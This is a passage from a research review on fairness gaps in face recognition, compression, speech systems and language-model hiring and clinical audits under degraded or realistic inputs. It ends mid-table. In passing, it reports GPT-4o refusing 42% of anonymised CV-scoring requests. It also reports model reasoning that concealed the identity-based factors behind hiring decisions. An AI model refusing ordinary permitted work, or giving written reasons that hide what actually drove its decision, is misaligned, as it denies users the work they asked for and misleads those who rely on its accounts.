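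The remaining gap was smaller in dim light. In the 2021 study, the odds of an error were 9% higher for darker-skinned people in bright images and 3% higher in dim ones. The 2022 paper states that the difference disappeared in dim light, but its significance tests support this for only three of the six detectors (Amazon's, Microsoft's and MogFace).

This doesn't show that detectors work equally well for everyone in dim light. The reference for each damaged image was the detector's output on the original, which was already dim. If the detector had missed people with darker skin more often in those originals, the comparison would not count those misses. So the result is compatible with the example from Barocas and colleagues, in which poor lighting itself harms detection more for people with darker skin.

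### Recognition in simulated police images

Police often search for a suspect using a blurred or low-resolution still from a camera. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, simulated such searches with artificial faces. They generated 50,000 faces with one program, StyleGAN3, and labeled each by race and gender with another, FairFace.

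In each of 256 repetitions, they drew a gallery of 167 faces and searched it with 167 images. The gallery included 83 of the 167 people they searched for. They changed the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution of the search images, one at a time. The face recogniser ArcFace scored how similar each search image was to every face in the gallery, and the system reported all faces that scored above a fixed threshold as matches.

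False negatives rose as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common near the original quality and generally became rarer as images got worse, although low contrast and high brightness could still produce many. These results contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that both kinds of error increase with degradation.

False positives were generally most common for Black women and least common for white men, but this gap narrowed as degradation increased. False negatives were generally more common for Asian and Black women, and that gap widened as degradation increased.

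### Fairer by one error type and less fair by another

The fixed threshold can explain this pattern. Blur removes detail from a face, which lowers its similarity to other people's faces and to the person's own photograph. Fewer pairs of different people then reach the threshold, so false positives fall towards zero for every group and leave little room for a gap. More genuine matches also fail to reach the threshold, and they can do so at different rates in different groups. In this invented example, both changes happen together:

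| | Sharp image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, group A | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| False positives, group B | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Gap in false positives | 0.08 points | 0.01 points |
| False negatives, group A | 1% | 20% |
| False negatives, group B | 2% | 35% |
| Gap in false negatives | 1 point | 15 points |

Whether blur makes the recogniser less fair depends on which error matters more. A false positive can make an innocent person a suspect, while a false negative can leave a guilty or missing person unidentified. A single accuracy figure would mostly reflect false negatives, because they are far more common. In Cuellar and colleagues' experiment, the highest false negative rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate.

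Even a low false positive rate can matter in a large search, because the system compares the image with every face in the gallery. At a rate of 0.01%, a gallery of 167 faces would produce about one false match in every 60 searches. A gallery of a million faces would produce about 100 false matches per search.

Whether the gap in false positives narrows also depends on how people use the system. If an officer lowers the threshold because a blurred image returned no matches, false positives will rise again, and the gap may return. A system that always lists the ten most similar faces would show the officer innocent people no matter how poor the image was.

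Synthetic faces limit what this experiment can show about real groups. StyleGAN3 was trained on Flickr photographs, and only about 5% of the faces it produced were labelled "Black". If the faces it generated for that group were more alike than those for other groups, false positives would rise even with a perfectly fair recogniser. Cuellar and colleagues assumed that neither the generator nor the labelling software made errors, and they tested only one recogniser.

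The design also makes matching easier than in a real investigation. When the person was in the gallery, the search image was an altered copy of the gallery image, so the person hadn't aged or changed expression. However, the researchers told the system to continue even when it couldn't detect a face, which may have lowered accuracy. This choice also means the results don't show how detection failures would affect each group.

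### Low-resolution photographs of real people

Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, measured false positives on photographs of real people. They trained versions of a small recogniser, EdgeFace-S, on sharp images and on images they had shrunk to 56 or 28 pixels across and enlarged again. They tested each version on Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset with four groups, at full size and at reduced resolutions. The table shows false positive rates in per cent for the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

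| Training images | African, full size | African, 56 px | African, 28 px | Caucasian, full size | Caucasian, 56 px | Caucasian, 28 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 56 px | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 28 px | 1.37 | 1.31 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For all three versions, the gap between the two groups was smaller at 28 pixels than at full size. For the version trained on sharp images, it fell from 0.67 to 0.33 percentage points. This test used a different recogniser and real faces, and its result matches the narrowing in the police simulation. However, the number of false matches is small. A rate of 0.03% is one false match in about 3,000 pairs, so the counts fell from 22 in one group and 2 in the other to 10 and 0.

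Training on low-resolution images did not reliably reduce disparity. Luevano and colleagues measured disparity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups have the same rate and rises as the rates become more unequal. In the 28-pixel test, the index was 0.42 for the version trained on sharp images, 0.45 for the 56-pixel version and 0.31 for the 28-pixel version. At full size, the three versions had almost equal indices, at 0.37, 0.36 and 0.39.

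In absolute terms, however, both low-resolution versions had a wider gap in false positives between African and Caucasian faces than the sharp version at every resolution in the table. The researchers set each version's threshold on a different dataset, so the extra false positives may partly reflect a looser threshold on this one, perhaps with fewer false negatives in return. The comparison between groups covers only false positives, so it can't show whether that happened.

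The gain in accuracy also depended on the test. On artificially shrunken images, both kinds of low-resolution training raised average accuracy, and the 28-pixel version did best. On TinyFace, a collection of photographs that were already small, 56-pixel training raised the search score from 52.6 to 54.7, but 28-pixel training lowered it to 49.3. Shrinking a sharp photograph doesn't reproduce the blur, sensor noise and compression of a real distant shot, so an audit that uses only shrunken images may also misjudge the gaps between groups.

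### Extreme compression

Some identity documents store a photograph in a printed barcode, which leaves less than a kilobyte for the face. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, tested how well recognisers work on faces compressed to 1,024 or 512 bytes. They used the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest equal error rates across the Asian, Black, Hispanic and white groups in the Color FERET dataset for one recogniser, a version of ArcFace.

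| Compression method | Gap at 1,024 bytes | Gap at 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0.18 points | 0.18 points |
| JPEG-AI | 0.26 points | 0.68 points |
| WebP | 0.32 points | 0.62 points |
| Hurtik and Sochor's own method (larger version) | 0.42 points | 0.54 points |
| HEIF | 0.51 points | 8.35 points |
| JPEG | 0.58 points | 12.30 points |
| JPEG 2000 | 3.62 points | 9.93 points |

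At 1,024 bytes, every method in the table except JPEG 2000 kept the gap below 0.6 points. At 512 bytes, ordinary JPEG produced a gap of more than 12 points, so an auditor who tested only the larger size would have missed a serious problem. The researchers' own method did well, but they also ran the comparison, so that result calls for some caution.

Compression hardly changed which groups had the most errors. With EdgeFace-XS, a weaker recogniser, JPEG 2000 compression to 1,024 bytes raised the error rate from 0.28% on uncompressed images to 5.19% for white people, from 0.31% to 7.43% for Hispanic people, from 0.87% to 7.67% for Asian people and from 0.98% to 9.85% for Black people. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 0.70 to 4.66 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 3.5 to 1.9, as in the cases of low-accuracy parity in speech recognition.

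Hurtik and Sochor also measured false positives. For each compression method, they adjusted the threshold so that the recogniser wrongly matched 1% of pairs overall. Compression could therefore only change how the false positives were distributed between groups, whereas in the police simulation the threshold stayed fixed and false positives could fall for everyone. The gap in false positives between ethnic groups narrowed only slightly, from 2.87 points without compression to 2.63 points with JPEG 2000, so the damage from JPEG 2000 came mainly through false negatives.

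Women had higher error rates than men in this dataset, at 0.82% versus 0.33% without compression and 8.92% versus 5.08% with JPEG 2000. The detection studies usually show the opposite pattern, so an auditor can't assume that the group with more detection errors will also have more recognition errors.

The evidence on skin tone is weaker because it comes from a second dataset of about 105 people, with skin tones estimated by a program. Three of the darker categories contained only four to seven people each, and the darkest had one of the lowest error rates. JPEG 2000 compression clearly widened the gap between skin tones, but how much is very uncertain. For ArcFace, the estimated increase was 12.7-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 46.6.

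### Compression that changes a person's appearance

Compression can also change how a person looks. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine neural compression models, which learn from example images how to shrink and rebuild a picture. At very small file sizes, the rebuilt faces of people in the African group often had lighter skin than the originals, while faces in other groups changed less.

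This difference barely showed up in standard measures of image quality such as PSNR and SSIM, which were almost identical for all four racial groups. The researchers found it by training a classifier to identify skin type and comparing its accuracy across groups as the files got smaller. They also asked people to label some of the images. On one model's most compressed images, people's accuracy in identifying the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%.

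The classifier's accuracy fell further than people's did, partly because it was biased. When the researchers blurred the original photographs without compressing them, the classifier assigned more than 30% of African faces to a skin type that is rare in that group, compared with at most 6% in the other groups. An auditor who relied on the classifier alone would have blamed some of its errors on compression.

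Training the compression models on racially balanced data helped with one dataset but not another. The problem persisted even when Qiu and colleagues trained a model only on African faces, possibly because it favoured the more common skin types within the group. Training only on people with the darkest skin type preserved that type much better. The fairest kind of model also depended on the feature. Models based on diffusion, a common technique for generating images, changed skin type most unequally and eye shape least unequally. The one model trained with an adversarial network showed the reverse pattern.

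These tests included far stronger compression than the barcode study used. The compressed images that people labelled had about 0.02 bits per pixel, or roughly 10 bytes for a 64-by-64-pixel face. A 512-byte image at the barcode study's working resolution has about 16 times as many bits per pixel. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether a recogniser could match the rebuilt faces to the right people, so a lighter-looking face is not in itself evidence of a recognition error.

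## Language models whose bias depends on the setting

When a language model assesses job candidates, the equivalent of street noise or a blurred photograph is the text in the prompt that isn't about the candidates. This includes the instructions, the job advert, the employer's description of itself and the requested answer format. A model may treat the same two candidates equally under one set of instructions and unequally under another.

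### The paired test

Audits of language models usually use a paired test. The auditor makes two copies of a CV or a patient note that differ in one detail, such as the name, and asks the model for a decision on each. The auditor doesn't need to know the right decision, because it should be the same for both copies.

The method comes from field experiments with human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes one from 2004 in which applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

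Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 pairs of CVs, each with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name. The model accepts both candidates in 600 pairs and rejects both in 300. It accepts only the Black candidate in 70 pairs and only the white candidate in 30. The gap in acceptance rates is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

However, the name changed the decision in 100 pairs. The gap can be zero even when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Gao and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it treated the two candidates differently in 15% of pairs, but the net gap was 3 points. Some of those differences may be due to the individual names rather than race.

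### A basic prompt and a realistic one

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that pass a simple paired test also pass a more realistic one. They used about 110 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

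The commercial models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open ones were Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

With a basic prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and the job's location. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps then reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

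The effect of each detail depended on the others, as the results for the commercial models show:

| Prompt | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Meta's company details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's company details, brief reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Meta's company details, brief reasoning and the top 10% rule | The gap returned |

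The last row used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate under the top 10% rule. Among the open models, Mistral's gap changed most, from 2 points with the basic prompt to 11 with Meta's details.

The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the Meta careers page's passages about diversity, which might have led the models to favour Black and female candidates. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

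Part of the explanation may be that the basic test was too easy to pass. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in that test, which left few borderline decisions for a name to change. In the realistic setting, they accepted 40% to 83%. Mistral had the largest fall in acceptance and the largest rise in bias. A small gap in the basic test is therefore weak evidence that race doesn't affect a model's decisions.

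### Written reasons and hidden causes

An employer can't rely on a model's written reasons to reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender in any setting with a significant gap. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 CVs where its decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found none. For one CV, the model described military IT experience as transferable when the candidate was "Tamika Williams" but counted the same experience against "Todd Baker". Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one.

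Removing names from CVs doesn't necessarily remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added a line about an alumni network to anonymised CVs, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether the models' internal representations of race and gender caused the gaps by altering those representations. Using separate, artificial examples, they averaged the model's internal numbers for each group and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race or gender. As the model processed a CV, they moved its numbers to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.

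This correction reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every setting where the researchers tested it, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a college was the only signal of race, which suggests the models had inferred race from the college. It requires access to a model's internals, so they could test it only on the four open models.

As a side effect, the correction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 54% to 67%. Closing a 12-point gap by raising only the lower group's rate would add only 6 points to the overall rate, so the correction probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone.

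The method may also work less well for race in medical uses. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that information about gender was concentrated in particular parts of three open models and was easy to change. Information about race was more spread out, and the researchers could only partly change its effects.

### Hiring studies from 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant racial gap. Two of the nine gaps would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black candidates by 0.7 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed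 no significant gap by race or gender.

The researchers conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation. They also used only one short prompt, which contained little information about the employer. The models in the 2025 study looked nearly fair under similar conditions, so the result for GPT-5.4-mini doesn't show how it would behave with a company's own text in the prompt.

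*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) extended the paired test to Japanese-style CVs. Female names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale across five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed one of the stronger effects, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made little difference, but removing the name eliminated almost all of the gap. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

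In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 CVs to five older models, which acted as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimated salary was higher for the male versions of the CVs, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

Those versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert.

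*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a similar split in an experiment with models from around 2023. The models were more likely to hire women than men, but most offered women lower pay.

### The wording of job adverts

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the job advert instead of the CV. They asked six small open models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's race but no qualifications. Some adverts used inclusive language, such as an invitation to people from underrepresented backgrounds. Others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which the researchers call coded exclusion.

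| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Exclusionary advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

The exclusionary wording lowered Black candidates' scores most, but only to about the level of white candidates' scores, because Black candidates had scored higher under the inclusive wording. An auditor who looked only at scores under exclusionary adverts would therefore miss most of the disparity against Black candidates that appears when comparing how far each group's scores fell. These results are averages over six models. With Mistral alone, non-white candidates scored 1.27 points below white ones under exclusionary adverts.

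The wording of the adverts changed which gender scored higher on average. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" produced average scores of 6.72 for women and 6.85 for men, while adverts that emphasised cooperation produced 7.53 for women and 7.11 for men.

The wording may justify some change in the scores, because an advert that welcomes people from underrepresented backgrounds gives a recruiter some reason to recommend the job to them. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of unfairness than one that changes an irrelevant detail. Leaving out qualifications probably also made race more influential than it would be with a full CV.

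### Whether the hiring studies agree

The table shows which candidates each study's models favoured:

| Study | What the models decided | Favoured by race | Favoured by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Whether to interview | Black candidates, in realistic prompts | Women, in realistic prompts |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to interview | White candidates in the 2023 model; Black candidates or neither later | Men in the 2023 model; women or neither later |
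| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Suitability score | Not tested | Women |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | Varied between models | Men |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | How strongly to recommend a job | Depended on the advert | Depended on the advert |

Models released since 2024 mostly favour women in interview decisions and suitability scores, and any racial gap in their interview decisions favours Black candidates. This pattern does not extend to salaries or job recommendations, and even suitability scores have exceptions. Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 CVs in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower.

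None of the 2026 studies used newer models to repeat the 2025 tests with company details, so it is unclear whether realistic prompts still create such large gaps.

### Rewritten patient messages

Clinical audits use the same method on patient notes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed medically irrelevant features of patients' messages, such as typos, extra white space and colourful language. These changes could make the models' treatment recommendations less accurate. The models were also consistently less accurate for female patients, even when the text had no gender markers. Differences in writing style or illness might explain that gap.

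Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, although people use them for quite different tasks.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 clinical texts. These included original cases and versions rewritten to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound uncertain or more expressive. Other versions presented the case as a conversation with an AI doctor or as a summary of one. For each text, the students and models answered whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or other resource.

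The researchers concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the students, while format affected the students more. For instance, AI-generated summaries led the students to recommend self-care over 30% more often. The evidence on format is more convincing because it is a count of how often recommendations changed.

For gender and style, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the rewritten ones. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer gets a low score, even if it is consistent. For example, a model that recommends self-care to 2% of patients and never changes its answer when the text is rewritten scores 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it to half of patients and changes a fifth of the answers, equally often in each direction, scores 0.28 bits. The models in the study almost never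 recommended self-care, so a low score on that question doesn't show that they were less consistent.

A larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 6,232 versions of clinical cases. It took the majority decision of ten qualified physicians on the original case as the right answer. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the average physician on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient used colourful language. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16 points. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate model on the original cases but lost less than 4 points under any rewrite.

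A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts as well as the tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. This supports the claim that the models reacted to irrelevant details. It isn't evidence that physicians are more consistent than the models, because the selection removed the cases where the physicians' majority decision changed.

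### Harm to everyone and harm to one group

A model that gives worse advice whenever patients use colourful language is unreliable, but not necessarily unfair to any group. To find out whether colourful language harms women more than men, an auditor needs four versions of each note, with the patient described as a woman or a man and the language either plain or colourful. An average fall in accuracy of 10 points could be an equal fall for women and men, or it could hide a robustness disparity, such as a fall of 14 points for women and 6 for men.

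The main results of the physician comparison and the MedPerturb study are average changes, not differences between women and men. If researchers swap the patient's gender but combine changes from woman to man with changes from man to woman, the result shows that gender affects the model's advice, but not whether women or men receive worse advice.

Even an equal fall could produce unequal results in practice if one group uses colourful language more often. Measuring how often each group uses it would require real messages from each group.

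### Answers that vary from run to run

Like the voice assistants described earlier, text models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a model might recommend a clinic visit for "Mr Lee" but not for "Ms Lee" by chance. Gao and colleagues, Hoffstedde and colleagues, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi minimized this randomness. That makes their results easier to repeat, but the results may not match what users see at ordinary settings. The physician comparison took the majority of three answers, which can hide instability that would affect a patient who receives only one.

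Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose comparing many answers to each version of a prompt:

1. The auditor collects the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the changed prompt.
2. A program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then scores how similar any two answers are.
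3. It compares the similarity scores among the original answers with the scores between original and changed answers. The difference between these two sets of scores is the effect size.
4. It repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the effect size. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that produce an effect at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling step is easiest to understand with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model recommends a visit in 7 of 10 runs for Mr Lee and 4 of 10 for Ms Lee. Randomly shuffling the 20 answers between the two names produces a difference of at least three about 37% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the name matters. If the model recommended a visit in 70 of 100 runs for Mr Lee and 40 of 100 for Ms Lee, shuffling would almost never produce a difference of 30 or more.

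The change may have had an effect even if the p-value is high, because the auditor may have collected too few answers or the similarity score may not capture the difference. For example, the program could score two answers as almost identical even though one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other recommends 50. A low p-value shows that the answers changed in meaning, but not that they became worse.

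The test also doesn't compare groups. Colourful language may have a statistically significant effect on the answers for women but not for men, even if the two effects are nearly the same size. When Rauba and colleagues told GPT-4 to play different roles, an effect of 0.28 was significant and one of 0.27 was not. An auditor must directly test the difference between the two groups' changes to establish a robustness disparity.

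Rauba and colleagues also recommend checking that a model responds to changes that should matter. In their example, advice about heart disease should depend on a patient's cholesterol but not on their name. Otherwise, a model that gives every patient the same advice would pass every paired test.

### Who decides which prompts are realistic

The researchers in these studies decided which prompts were realistic, and their choices affected the results. Karvonen and Marks copied real company descriptions but typically left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would include. They also wrote the top 10% rule themselves. To study Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning, they used a milder version that raised its acceptance rate to 39%. Relaxing the rule was sensible because a model that rejects everyone can't show a gap, but another researcher could have chosen a different rule and found a different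 gap.

The number of plausible prompts also grows quickly. Four anti-bias instructions, two answer formats, four choices of company text (including none) and an optional top 10% rule make 64 combinations. Reporting only the largest gap would exaggerate the problem, while testing only one combination might miss it. Automated searches can explore more combinations, but someone still has to judge whether an employer would use the prompts the searches find.

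Physicians can judge better than software developers whether a rewritten note describes the same case, but their agreement on a yes-or-no question doesn't prove that two notes are medically equivalent. The style of the rewrites may also be unrealistic. MedPerturb created its expressive versions by telling a model to add words such as "wow" and "woah" to patients' messages. Real messages would be a better guide to how patients write.

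An employer or hospital can avoid much of the guesswork by testing the exact prompt it uses, on CVs or notes like those it receives, and repeating the test whenever the prompt changes. An outside auditor often can't see that prompt. The next best option is to ask several employers or clinicians for typical prompts, fix the list before seeing any results, and publish the gap between groups for every prompt on it.

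## Why the same perturbation harms groups unequally

Adding the same noise to everyone's recordings can raise one group's error rate more than another's. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the right fix depends on which one applies. For example, more training data can't restore sound that a telephone line has removed.

### Distance from the decision boundary

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer. The border between two regions is a decision boundary, and a small perturbation can move a nearby input across it and change the answer. If one group's inputs lie closer to the boundary, perturbations of the same size change the answer for more of that group, even if the model was right about everyone beforehand.

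Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. For a group P and a push of size τ, they define it as:

RB(P, τ) = | share of P farther than τ from the boundary − share of everyone else farther than τ |

Both shares count only inputs that the model classifies correctly. In the paper's example, the model classifies every member of two groups correctly, but 70% of one group and 30% of the other lie within τ of the boundary. The robustness bias is |0.3 − 0.7| = 0.4. An attacker who pushed every input by τ straight towards the boundary would cut accuracy to 30% for the first group and 70% for the second. A second model with a different boundary is also 100% accurate on the same data, so an audit of accuracy on clean data would not distinguish the two. However, the second model has 30% of each group within τ of its boundary, so its robustness bias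 is zero.

Ordinary noise pushes inputs in random directions. Suppose it moves each input towards or away from a straight boundary by a normally distributed amount. If group A's inputs all lie 1 unit from the boundary and group B's all lie 2 units away, the following shares cross it:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
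| 2 units | 31% | 16% | 15 points |
| 10 units | 46% | 42% | 4 points |

The margin explanation therefore implies that a gap grows and then shrinks as noise gets stronger. The speaker-verification results in *InterBias-SV* give this mixed support. With environmental noise and with other people's voices, the average gap between men's and women's error rates was largest at the middle of three noise levels, but with artificial random noise it was smallest there. Each noisy test used only 555 trials per gender, so chance could have produced either pattern.

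The boundary of a deep neural network is too complicated for anyone to calculate exact distances to it. Nanda and colleagues estimated these distances with adversarial attacks, which search for a small change that flips the answer, and with randomised smoothing, which finds a radius within which the answer probably won't change. They compared the estimates with exact distances from a simple model across 151 groups and classes. The estimates from attacks were correct about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 83% of cases, and those from smoothing were correct in 67%, compared with about half for guessing.

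In every model tested that estimates age from photographs, images of Black people tended to be less robust than images of other people, and images of Asian people tended to be more robust. For other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25, the result varied between models. Nanda and colleagues concluded that both the data and the model contribute to these differences.

The margin explanation describes where a group's inputs lie relative to the decision boundary, but not why. An auditor can test the explanation by comparing people from two groups whose unperturbed inputs are equally far from the boundary. If noise still harms one group more, distance isn't the whole explanation. The difference between the model's two highest scores is easier to compute than distance and can be used in its place. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) shows that this substitute works well in some image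 classifiers, but that in others its reliability differs between classes. In those models, the substitute alone could create an apparent gap between groups or hide a real one.

### Noise that the model has learned to expect

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove that equally noisy information about everyone can produce unequal errors. Their simplest example works as follows, with an exam added for illustration. A university predicts applicants' ability from an exam score, which equals true ability plus random luck with a variance of 1. Two-thirds of applicants belong to group A, whose ability has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The rest belong to group B, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. (The paper's text swaps the group sizes, but its results match this version.)

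A very high score usually includes some good luck, so the best straight-line prediction pulls every score towards the overall average ability, which is 2:

predicted ability = 6/11 + 8/11 × score

The average prediction is 1.27 for group A, which is 0.27 too high, and 3.45 for group B, which is 0.55 too low. The average squared error is 0.64 for group A and 0.90 for group B. Collecting more data wouldn't reduce these errors, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

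The size of the gap depends on λ, the variance of the noise divided by the total variance of the scores, which is 3/11 here. If the groups have means m, variances v and population shares p, the gaps in this example are:

gap in average error = λ(m_B − m_A) = 0.82

gap in squared error = λ²(v_B − v_A) + λ²(m_B − m_A)²(p_A − p_B) = 0.26

Including each applicant's group as an input to the model removes the gap in average error. But two equally able applicants from different groups then receive predictions that differ by 1.8 on average.

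This differs from a typical audit, in which the auditor adds noise after training. A model trained on perfectly accurate scores would predict that ability equals the score. If the exam then became noisy, the average squared error would be 1 for both groups. Training on noisy scores reduces this error for both groups, but more for one than the other. Developers often train on noisy data to make models more robust, so they may create a disparity between groups.

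Khani and Liang also added noise to real data. The gap in squared error between races grew when models predicted crime rates in US communities and when they predicted law students' grades without race as an input. The gap between male and female law students, whose averages were similar, did not grow. This fits the theory, which attributes the gap to differences between the groups' distributions. However, the proof covers only linear models, so the same cause is possible but unproven in speech and face models.

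### Information that the perturbation removes

A perturbation can also destroy more of the information in one group's input than in another's. In *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) passed recordings of 630 American speakers through codecs, which compress speech for transmission. They then used a program called ViSQOL to predict how good each processed recording would sound to a listener by comparing it with the original.

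Every codec preserved men's speech better than women's. The table gives the difference between the average scores in standard deviations:

| Codec | Type | Difference in favour of men |
|---|---|---|
| G.711 (two versions) | Traditional telephone | 1.18 and 1.24 |
| G.729A | Traditional telephone | 1.06 |
| Opus, 8 kilobits per second | Internet calls | 0.87 |
| Opus, 24 kilobits per second | Internet calls | 0.23 |
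| EnCodec, 3 kilobits per second | Neural network | 0.08 |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | Neural network | 0.37 |

Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that the fixed rules of telephone codecs suit the frequencies of male voices. They didn't test this, and the explanation fits G.711 poorly, because that codec rounds each sound sample without using any model of the voice. Another possible cause is that telephone codecs discard all sound above 4,000 hertz, where women's "s" sounds tend to carry more of their energy than men's do. Researchers could test this by removing those frequencies without applying a codec.

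Different codecs also affected different groups. EnCodec preserved Romance languages better than Germanic ones by about a third of a standard deviation, while the difference was much smaller for the telephone codecs. *Speech Quality Factors for Traditional and Neural-Based Low Bit Rate Vocoders* (2020) reports listening tests in which one traditional codec scored best on recordings of two men, whereas neural codecs scored best when the first speaker was a woman.

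ViSQOL predicts sound quality rather than word errors, so the 2025 results don't show that speech recognisers make more mistakes on women's telephone calls. As with noise, human transcripts would show whether the words can still be made out.

### Groups and conditions missing from the training data

A model may do badly on a group because its training data contained few examples of that group. *DeepFense* (2026) reports evidence of this in systems that detect faked speech. Systems trained on one collection had error rates up to 12.6 percentage points higher for women. When trained on CodecFake, in which 81% of the recordings are of women, all five systems tested had higher error rates for men, by up to 4.7 points. The paper attributes the reversal to the gender balance, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

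*VSRo-200* (2026) found that lip-reading models trained on both genders gave more balanced results than models trained on one, but a gap of about 8 points in word error rate (WER) remained for speakers who appeared in the training data.

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, varied the gender balance directly. They gave Whisper-small further training on 11 sets of audiobook recordings of equal size, from all men to all women. They then tested each version on more difficult recordings from the same collection. The table shows WER in per cent for some of the versions:

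| Share of women in the added training data | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 0% | 8.5 | 8.4 |
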